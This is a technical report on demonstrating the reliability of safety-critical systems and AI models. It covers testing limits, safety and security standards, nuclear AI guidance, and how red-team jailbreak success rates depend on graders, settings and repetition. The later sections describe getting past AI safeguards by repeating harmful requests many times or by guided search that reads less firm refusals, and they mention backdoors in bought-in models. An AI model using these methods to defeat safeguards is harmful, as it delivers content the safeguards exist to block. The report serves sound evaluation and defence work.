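The best-known target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a critical system failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not unreasonable. But demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single copy of the system.

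Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Extrapolating from earlier failures can still require impractically long tests. Reliability growth models use the intervals between successive failures, as developers find and fix bugs, to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs. Even assuming the model held all the way to the target, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The flaws users trigger most often tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer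 to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

A developer's good record adds little assurance that its next product will meet the target. If all n of its earlier products did, and the assessor began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that probability is 11/12, which is far too low for an aircraft.

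A Bayesian assessor runs into the same obstacle. For an assessor who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that a program will run for a further time t after a failure-free time t₀:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe the program run without failure for a billion hours, or already have strong reasons to believe it is reliable.

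These test times depend on how often the system receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. They warn that slower systems usually take longer over each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The hypothetical assistant would receive 3 billion requests in only 300 days, so a claim of one failure per billion requests is not absurd. But most of the evidence would have to come from users after release, and the model would have to stay the same for those 300 days.

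Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from these limits. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as an impossible demand that wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. Others used the impossibility of demonstrating a rate to defend certification based on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can settle which certification practices are better without asking which lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They also see a benefit when a calculation exposes weak grounds for confidence. They deny having set any universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

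### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers might need fewer tests if they could also count evidence from the design. Ordinary Bayesian inference allows this but requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience.

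Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs he or she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' design goal. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. The claim was that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the design goal was a rate a hundred times lower. Let ε be the goal, p the claimed bound and θ the prior confidence that the car meets the goal. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior places all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the unfavourable belief just above p, where a bad car is most likely to get through the test by luck. The confidence after n clean miles is

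θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives the miles required. The right-hand column below uses the same formula for the hypothetical assistant, with a claimed bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design goal of 1 in 1,000,000.

| Starting point | Clean miles for the car | Clean requests for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free bound, no prior belief | 275 million | 29,956 |
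| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million | about 7,500 |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million | about 52,000 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing needed by three-quarters, but the assessor has to justify that confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple backup systems that stop the car safely and can be verified by conventional methods. The hypothetical assistant has no such backup, because its filter is a trained model.

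The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal, however long the system runs without failure, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal. Once failures occur, it requires a great deal of testing. In an example with 43 deaths and a claim slightly stricter than the human rate, it required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation.

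Both calculations assume that tests are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when the assessor has some doubt about this. Confidence rises at first with each failure-free test, but eventually falls and approaches zero, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that conditions stayed easy. A test set for an assistant could have this problem if most of its requests were slight rewordings of one another.

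Salako and Muhammad also found that a calculation meant to be cautious can be too optimistic if the records show only that a classifier failed and not how. A filter can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through, so a tester should count these two kinds of error separately.

### A numerical target for a trained component

Kläs and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a component that recognises stop signs for a car. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the system should be below 0.002, and they ask for 99.99 percent confidence that it is. On 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign, a component with a probability of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200. A component has to miss fewer than 149 to pass.

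This result holds only if the developers did not use the images in training, the images are representative of those the car will encounter, and their labels are correct. Language models add a further complication, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Kläs and colleagues doubt that developers can make data problems small enough to ignore at reasonable cost, so they quantify some of them.

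If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, they assume the worst, which is that every wrong label hides a miss. The allowed number of misses then falls from 148 to 63. They treat use outside the intended conditions just as severely. The component in the example is for public streets in Germany, and nobody can test it representatively on everything else, so they count every use outside that scope as a certain failure. If q is the probability of such use, then

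failure probability ≤ (tested bound) × (1 − q) + q.

With q = 0.0005, the tested bound has to fall from 0.002 to about 0.0015. Safeguards can raise it again. If a monitor catches 85 out of 200 misses while the car is running, the developer can claim with the required confidence that it catches at least 30 percent of misses, and the tested bound can be as high as about 0.0021.

The value of q comes from fleet data and expert judgement, because there is usually no purely statistical way to obtain it. A developer could include attackers' requests in the formula as use outside the intended scope. But if 1 in 10,000 requests to the assistant came from an attacker, the bound could never fall below 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 failures a day, even if almost none of the attacks succeeded. The developer would also need to estimate how often attackers try.

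### Searching for a rare error

Suppose the developer has shown convincingly that the assistant gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million. At 10 million requests a day, the assistant would give about 10 harmful answers a day by chance, mostly to people who did not want them.

Suppose a system fails on one in a million random variants of ordinary requests, and an attacker sends a million independent variants. The probability of at least one success is about 63 percent, and at one request a second the attack takes less than 12 days. With 3 million variants, the probability rises to 95 percent. The developer also needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even after that many clean tests, the developer therefore cannot rule out a flaw that an attacker would very probably find with the same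 number of random tries.

The failure rate is still correct in this example. The attacker has made many ordinary draws, and an operator could predict the result from the rate and the number of requests. Red-team experiments show a similar effect when testers repeat their attempts.

After one success, an attacker's chance of another depends on whether the assistant fails at random or always fails on particular requests. If every request has the same one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the attacker would need about another million tries to get a second one. If the assistant always fails on one particular request in a million, the attacker can reuse that request and share it with others. If 1,000 people a day start sending it, harmful answers rise from about 10 a day to about 1,010. The failure probability per request is then about a hundred times what the developer measured,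 although the assistant has not changed.

A guided search can find such a request much sooner. Suppose a request triggers the flaw only if it has six particular features, each of which appears independently in 1 of 10 ordinary requests. All six occur together in one request in a million, so an attacker who learns nothing from refusals needs a million tries on average. But if the replies reveal when one more feature is right, perhaps because the refusals become less firm, the attacker can find the features one at a time, in about 10 tries each, or 60 in total. An assistant that refused in the same words every time would give this attacker much less help.

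The six features are invented, but testers of self-driving cars already use guided search. Salako and Muhammad mention methods such as importance sampling, which reach rare dangerous situations faster than ordinary driving does. In importance sampling, the tester makes such situations more common and gives each failure in them a proportionally smaller weight. If a situation occurs 1,000 times as often in the test as on the road, each failure in it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The tester must know how common the situation is on the road and typically also needs a validated simulation. An attacker needs neither, because one failure is enough, however rare it is in ordinary use.

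### Changes in users, versions and intent

In the formula p = Σ D(x) × f(x), a new group of users changes D, the distribution of requests. Suppose the one-in-a-million rate comes entirely from questions about laboratory chemistry, which make up 1 request in 1,000 and produce a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000. If several universities adopt the assistant and the share of these questions rises to 1 in 20, the overall rate rises to 1 in 20,000, or 500 harmful answers a day at 10 million requests a day. Testers could have predicted this increase from the new mix of requests only if they had recorded failures by subject. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another.

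An update to the model changes f, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tester used the software version that the claim covers. AI developers may update their models often, and repeating the tests each time would be expensive.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version of a car an assessor can reuse for a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the new version needs to drive 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had 90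 percent prior confidence that the old version met its design goal and has no such direct confidence in the new one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Moving the assistant from ordinary users to attackers also changes its environment. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who was 90 percent confident about the old environment must be more than 10 percent confident that the failure rate in the new one is no higher. Otherwise the method guarantees no confidence in the new claim. Attackers choose their requests to cause failures, so few developers could defend even 10 percent confidence that attackers will cause failures no more often per request than ordinary users do. For most developers, then, even millions of clean tests on ordinary traffic would guarantee no confidence in a claim about the failure rate under attack.

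## How safety and security standards treat attacks

Engineers must certify chemical plants and cars even though theorists disagree about whether attacks have a rate. Their safety standards limit how often a protective function may fail, but their security standards mostly grade the attacker or the difficulty of the attack, and do not estimate how many attacks will occur.

### Numerical targets in IEC 61508

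IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, such as a system that closes a valve when a tank is about to overflow. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which fixes the range its failure probability must fall in. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the ranges are:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
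| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For functions that act more often or all the time, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

Suppose the tank's ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in 10 years, and the operator will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3. If the valve sticks open once in 1,000 years on average and staff test it once a year, it will stay stuck for about six months before anybody notices. Its probability of failure on demand is

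0.001 per year × 0.5 years = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000, so the valve alone uses up the whole allowance. Testing it every three months cuts the figure to 0.000125 and leaves room for failures of the sensor and the electronics.

This calculation covers only random hardware failures. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing, with stricter requirements at higher SILs. The engineer assumes that a team that followed the SIL 3 methods has produced software good enough for a SIL 3 function. So even without attackers, the claimed failure probability is justified partly by the development process.

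Bloomfield and colleagues point out that safety standards already require engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorized actions" in their hazard analysis. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains this rule and refers to IEC 62443 for security guidance. However, the possibility of an attack does not change the calculated failure probability, so the shutdown function keeps its SIL 3 figure even if an outsider can reach its controller over the company network.

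### Grades for attackers and attacks

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, also has four levels, but defines them mainly by the type of attacker. Security level 1 means protection against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 adds protection against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. At level 3, the attackers have sophisticated means, skills specific to industrial control systems, and moderate resources and motivation. Level 4 attackers have the same means and skills, but extensive resources and high motivation.

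The plant owner divides the system into zones with similar security needs and sets a target level for each. Suppliers state which level their products can reach when properly configured, and an assessor judges which level the installed system has achieved. A SIL 3 function is supposed to fail about a tenth as often as a SIL 2 function, but security levels 2 and 3 have no such numerical relation. The same equipment can need SIL 3 and security level 2, because the two scales are separate, although both are numbered 1 to 4.

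ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, instead gives each attack a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low, based on how easily somebody could carry it out. One permitted method adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. On the example scale in the standard's annex, an attack that takes up to a month (4 points) and needs an expert (6), restricted information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 18, which gives a medium rating. Scores up to 13 give a high rating, and scores of 25 or more give a very low one.

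The points resemble the measure of attacker effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted, but they are much coarser. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, and one that takes up to six months gets 17. The scale doesn't give the probability that an attacker who spends that effort will succeed. The analyst combines the feasibility rating with a damage rating to get a risk value from 1 to 5, which the car maker uses to decide which risks to treat.

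Nuclear security uses a design basis threat, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as the attributes and characteristics of potential insiders or outsiders against whom operators design and evaluate physical protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excludes sabotage from its numerical safety goals and publishes a general description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. They are well trained and willing to kill or die, may have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The commission keeps the details secret, including the number of attackers. It also stages mock assaults on plants to test their defences.

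The operator therefore has to show that the plant can withstand a specified enemy, but does not have to estimate how often that enemy will attack. American rules also do not require the operator to defend the plant against attack by an enemy state, which is the government's responsibility.

### What attackers change in a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues' example of an infusion pump shows how a threat model affects an existing safety case. The hazards stay the same, since the pump can still deliver too much of a drug, but the analyst may have to revise the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident.

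The original case rested on the claim that the pump delivers its service. The revised case also needs a claim that the pump does not help anyone attack it or other systems, and another about confidentiality. The pump's control algorithm may be worth stealing, and an attacker can use product details or a list of the development tools to prepare an attack.

Other claims keep their wording but need more support. The claim that the pump is configured correctly may now depend on restricted access to the configuration tools and a check by a second person. Staff training has to include security. The claim that the supplied pump is equivalent to the tested one becomes especially important, because somebody in the supply chain could deliberately alter the supplied pump.

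An attacker can also undermine the evidence. Safety standards already require developers to justify trust in their tools, but that usually means ruling out accidental errors. Bloomfield and colleagues add that an attacker might compromise a tool so that it inserts malicious code or omits findings from its reports. If an analysis tool reports no faults, the reader of the safety case needs a reason to believe nobody has tampered with the tool.

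These changes make an explicit threat model necessary. The claim "the pump works acceptably" may hold against a curious patient but fail against an attacker who has the design documents and access to the hospital network. The case must describe the attackers. It must also identify any protection it assumes, such as a hospital firewall, because the pump's manufacturer does not control that protection.

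Claims about the future are the hardest to maintain. Staff can test a worn pump and replace it with an identical one, and the old failure rate applies again. But the new pump has the same vulnerabilities, which attackers have had years to study and may now have better tools to exploit. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the weakening of security controls may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in use and plans for refurbishing it. The safety case should also include the operator's plans for detecting and responding to malicious events.

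Bloomfield and colleagues match the security claims to supporting controls in a NIST catalogue. Under the claim about configuration, for example, they list account management, separation of duties and giving each user the fewest privileges possible. They compare such controls to the methods that safety standards recommend for each SIL, although security controls also cover the organisation that runs the system. The comparison suggests that the controls and the methods share a weakness. A complete set of controls shows that the operator followed good practice, but somebody still has to argue that those controls would stop the attackers in the threat model.

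Safety and security can also conflict. Many railways and power plants have systems that stop when something goes wrong. In a 2016 follow-up, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that an attacker can deny service relatively easily by triggering this safe response. They also describe the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations, cut off 80,000 customers and disrupted the power companies' telephone systems. Because operators may misjudge which threats to design for, Bloomfield and colleagues want critical systems to be able to recover from attacks that get through.

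The follow-up also includes attack frequency in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues study large infrastructures by simulating cyberattacks on their components many times and counting losses such as failed components. They define the attacks by capability and frequency, and require the analyst to justify why these represent the attacks the real system might face. The simulation can show how losses vary with the assumed frequency, but the analyst has to get that frequency from another source.

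### The Homeland Security risk analysis

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to supply such figures for terrorism in a bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006, that ranked 28 biological agents. Its analysts divided an attack into a sequence of events, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target, and relied on experts for the probabilities at each branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined them with casualty estimates.

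The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). It objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, and recommended models in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims, so that a new defence can change their choice. It also found the assessment needlessly complicated and advised the department not to base decisions on it until the problems were corrected.

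A second committee examined the department's methods more widely in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The department often calculated risk as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. The committee warned that these factors depend on each other when the opponent is intelligent. Suppose an analyst thinks a site is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the attackers can tell which. They attack a weak site with probability 0.5 and succeed with probability 0.8. For a strong site the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.3 for threat and 0.5 for vulnerability, and their product is 0.15. But the probability of a successful attack is

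0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.21.

Multiplying the averages understates the risk because attackers prefer the weak site.

The 2010 committee's most serious criticism was that nobody had tested whether the department's methods for analyzing risks other than natural disasters were valid and reliable. It therefore found none of those methods good enough to support decisions.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues discussed the criticisms of the bioterrorism assessment and defended probabilistic methods. They argued that a probability can express what an analyst currently knows. They also compared several approaches and concluded that no single one was likely to be sufficient in such a new field. Their defense is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to ban attack probabilities altogether, but a weaker answer to the 2010 committee, which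 wanted evidence that the department's methods worked.

### Guidance for AI in nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has had to consider how the established methods apply to AI. Its 2026 research report, ONR-RRR-133, consists of two documents by Adelard, the consultancy where Bloomfield and Stroud worked when they wrote the 2013 paper.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why good process gives less assurance for AI than for conventional software. A reviewer of conventional software can trace a requirement through the design to the finished program. A machine-learned component's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so the reviewer cannot trace a requirement this way. Correcting one error can also change the component's behaviour on inputs it previously handled well.

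To justify a computer-based safety system, the British nuclear industry normally has the developer demonstrate excellence at every stage of production and independent assessors carry out their own checks. Adelard finds both difficult for trained models, because developers have no settled good practice to follow and assessors can often do little more than test the model from the outside. Such tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a model that behaves well on two similar inputs may still behave badly on one between them.

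Adelard considers AI failures systematic in principle but finds it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can describe exactly which inputs cause them. This departs from IEC 61508, which deals with systematic faults through process requirements, and it means assessors need a failure rate. Adelard judges that an AI component cannot feasibly match the reliability of conventional software at present. It also warns against using a model's own confidence score as a probability in reliability calculations.

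The justification must therefore focus on the system around the AI. Adelard describes three possible arguments: the system can tolerate any failure of the AI, other components or people will prevent harm, or the AI reduces risks more serious than those it creates. For the last argument, the operator must still show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety law.

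Showing that the system can tolerate any failure is particularly useful against attackers. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water, but a mechanical stop keeps the valve within a range that is always safe. The operator doesn't need to know how often the AI makes mistakes or whether an attacker caused them. The argument holds as long as the attacker cannot change the stop. Adelard expects such arguments to work only where the possible outputs are simple or physical constraints apply, and an assistant that can write any text has no comparable safe range.

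The companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes a graded rating for AI in plant control systems. The rating depends on how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and on whether monitors or operators could detect the failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
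| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this table because it may be hard to determine. Its example is an input unlike anything in the training data, where the probability of failure is hard to estimate and may change after an update. A component that fails once a week therefore gets the same rating as one that fails once a century, if the effects and the chance of detection are the same.

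The distinction between detectable and undetectable failures matters even more when someone causes the failure deliberately. Adelard counts plausible but wrong outputs as undetectable failures. Only some failures in ordinary use will be of this kind, but an attacker can keep trying inputs until one produces a wrong answer that operators will believe. An assessor who expects attacks should therefore be cautious about using the upper row of the table.

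ONR-RRR-133 also identifies security problems specific to AI. Most commercial systems start from a model that another company has trained, and the buyer may know little about its code or data. Adelard warns that such a model may contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave under particular conditions. Ordinary test inputs are unlikely to trigger the backdoor, but whoever planted it can trigger it at will. This is the AI version of the supply-chain problem in the infusion pump case. The route map lists security-informed safety as a research area.

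These research proposals are not yet a finished standard that assessors can apply. Adelard considers existing AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. It recommends that regulators begin with AI that informs, advises or has limited control before considering fully autonomous systems. ONR (2026) has since reported on a seven-month project in which regulators and industry explored how to provide assurance for AI in computer vision and data classification.

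### Whether grades avoid probability

A grade that describes only an attacker or an amount of effort need not involve probability. "This control system withstands attackers with simple means and few resources" is a conditional claim, and testers can look for counterexamples without knowing how many such attackers exist. But deciding which grade is sufficient usually requires a judgement about likelihood.

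Under the risk assessment procedure in IEC 62443, the owner considers the likelihood of each threat before setting a target security level. An owner may choose level 2 over level 3 because they believe that well-equipped attackers are unlikely to come, or that the harm those attackers could do would not justify the cost of stopping them, but the chosen level does not show the reason.

The cost of a rejected defence can give a rough idea of the attack probability implied by the decision. Suppose better protection would cost £1 million a year and would certainly prevent an attack that causes £500 million in damage. An owner who rejects it purely because the expected benefit is too small is acting as if the probability of a successful attack is below 1 in 500 a year. A critic can ask whether that figure is plausible even if the owner never wrote it down.

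ISO/SAE 21434 makes the probability even harder to see because its risk value uses the ease of an attack in place of the likelihood that risk analysts normally use. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out can receive a higher risk value than a difficult one that several criminal groups are attempting, even if the damage is the same. This is reasonable when analysts know nothing about attackers' motives, but when they do know something, the risk value leaves it out.

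The vehicle scale would also be too coarse for the hypothetical AI assistant. Anyone can use the assistant at any time with an ordinary computer, so an attack scores no points for access or equipment. If it needs no inside knowledge either, an attack that takes an expert a month scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 is still graded as high feasibility. An attack that a beginner can copy from a website in five minutes scores 0 and gets the same grade. The developer would need a finer scale to tell whether a new safeguard had increased the effort from five minutes to a month.

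A design basis threat separates more clearly what the operator must resist from what lies outside the operator's duty. The state may have taken responsibility for an attacker that is left out, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the attack is improbable. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that designers may also leave out a known threat because they consider it incredible or ignore it for some other reason. A reader needs to know which reason applies, because the decision to exclude a threat as incredible depends on a probability judgement that may become outdated.

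Graded ratings are therefore useful for estimating the chance that an attack succeeds, provided testers test the system against the attackers or level of effort that the grade specifies. Developers still need to consider how many attacks will come, because the hypothetical assistant would get the same grade with 2 serious attempts a year as with 200. They could report their assumed range for the number of attempts beside the grade, so that a reviewer can challenge it separately from the test results.

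## What red-team experiments measure

Testers can measure how well a system withstands a given kind of attacker by playing that attacker. Littlewood and colleagues had proposed measuring security by the effort a breach takes, and in early 1993 two of them joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to see whether collecting such data was feasible. Most red teams that attack AI models now report a success rate instead, which is easier to measure than effort but depends heavily on how the testers set up the test.

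### Measuring effort at Chalmers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment. The target was a Unix network of 22 workstations and one file server, which its ordinary users kept using throughout. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Each had a normal account and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. Of the 22 who came to the first briefing, 13 reported at least one attack or breach during the next seven weeks.

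The researchers wanted to measure skill and experience as well as time and other resources, so they had the students describe their background in advance, fill in a form before, during and after each attack, and fill in another for each breach. The students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. All nine students who tried the most common method took control of a workstation, and seven went on to take control of the server. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students mostly knew already. The system's administrator noticed almost none of this and took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker, so a count of breaches based on what he noticed would have been almost useless.

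The researchers could not turn their records into a single measure of effort. A student's working time was fairly easy to count, but it was harder to decide how much effort to record when a student left a program running on many machines at once, used free software that somebody else had written, or set a trap and waited for another user to trigger it. Some students reported only their time at the keyboard and left out planning. Students also disagreed about what counted as one attack, so the same two steps appear as one attack in some reports and two in others.

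Many students stopped trying once they controlled the server, and a few seemed disappointed that it had been so easy. Others announced an attack but never reported how it ended.

Later work at Chalmers came closer to measuring a rate. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) proposed that an attack has three phases. While attackers are still learning about the system, breaches are rare and mostly luck. Breaches become much more likely when attackers start trying the standard methods, then rare again when those methods run out and attackers have to invent new ones. In the middle phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard rate, so Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the usual reliability methods might apply there.

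That partly answers a question Littlewood and colleagues left open about the shape of the hazard rate, though the data come from students and the three phases are only a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the value of an hour of attack depends on the phase in which it occurs. A test that stops while the testers are still learning makes a system look stronger than it is, and a rate measured in the middle phase overstates what the same people will achieve once they run out of known methods.

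Data on effort are so scarce that engineers have reused the Chalmers figures for very different systems. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates how long an attacker with a ready-made method takes to compromise part of an industrial control system. The Chalmers student experiments suggested about 4 hours for a team of two. McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether this meant 4 hours of work altogether or 4 hours for each person, and chose 8 hours "somewhat arbitrarily".

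Their case study still shows why effort is worth estimating. Security improvements had removed 86 percent of the system's known vulnerabilities, but the attacker's best route ran through a component where only 42 percent had been removed. The estimated time to compromise there rose by just 13 to 30 percent, depending on the attacker's skill. An engineer who counted only vulnerabilities would have greatly overestimated the improvement in security.

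### What an attack success rate depends on

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Red teams usually score jailbreaks by their attack success rate:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one successful answer in K attempts) / (requests tested).

Every part of this fraction depends on a choice. Developers protect their models much better against some requests than others, so testers can raise or lower the rate by changing the mix of requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example in which defeating the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A success rate averaged over both categories would not accurately describe either one.

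Experimenters also have to decide what counts as a successful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the average success rates over the three target models.

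| | Keyword check | Classifier | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Attack C | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Attack A ranks best of the eight by the keyword check and worst by the language-model grader. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers that the scoring had selected for one model and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping. No grader is consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier scores attack A much higher than the language model does and attacks B and C much lower. To find out which grader is right, testers would need people to label the individual answers.

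A grader's false positives inflate the measured attack success rate more as the number of attempts per request grows. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the grader mistakes 1 refusal in 100 for a harmful answer. If the grader's mistakes are independent, then after 100 attempts at each request it will have recorded at least one success for about 63 percent of the requests. Testers who check a grader on single answers should therefore also check it on the highest-scoring answer from a hundred attempts.

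Red-team results also depend on the target model's settings. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists as a common flaw always choosing the model's most likely next word, which removes the random variation that real users and attackers encounter. It also criticizes tests that mix attacks allowed one try with attacks allowed many. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ties its results to the exact model version, prompt template, sampling method, number of answers and judge. Its results are comparable with each other because it uses one judge throughout, but another judge might disagree.

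Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing such settings. On one model, the first attack led by 32 percentage points under the original rules but trailed by 50 points when both attacks could produce at most five answers per request. The change also altered how the first attack searched, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, and classes common problems as failures of conceptual coherence or measurement validity. A comparison is incoherent if the rates measure different things, such as how often a single attempt works and how often at least one of a hundred works. It is invalid if the graders mislabel the answers. A reviewer needs to know the requests, testers, number of attempts, grader and settings behind a success rate before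 deciding what it supports in a safety case.

### The arithmetic of repetition

By the formula for independent tries, an attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. But an average success rate of 1 percent can also come from requests that differ. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2 percent of the time. The average over single attempts is still 1 percent, while after 100 attempts the share of requests with a success is

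½ × (1 − 0.98^100) = 43 percent.

| Attempts at each request | All requests succeed 1% of the time | Half never succeed, half succeed 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two models, and a test with ten barely can. After 1,000 attempts per request, one model has complied with every request at least once, while the other has refused half of them every time. To find out which model they have, developers need to repeat each request many times and report the results for each request separately.

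Which figure matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker needs one particular recipe, there is a 50 percent chance that it is in the protected half of the recipes. An attacker who would accept any recipe can target the weaker half, where a series of 100 attempts succeeds 87 percent of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 without any jailbreak. In their main test, none of the requests succeeded according to any of the three graders. They then sent each request 100 times in the same words, with an ordinary level of randomness in the model's output. At least one answer succeeded for half of the requests according to the language-model grader, and for all of them according to the keyword check. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so part of the increase may come from grading errors. Llama 2 is also an old model with 7 billion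 parameters, and newer models may behave differently.

The first result is compatible with the second. With no successes in 50 single attempts, the bound for failure-free tests allows a success probability of up to about 5.8 percent per attempt. If every request had that probability, at least one of 100 attempts at a request would succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

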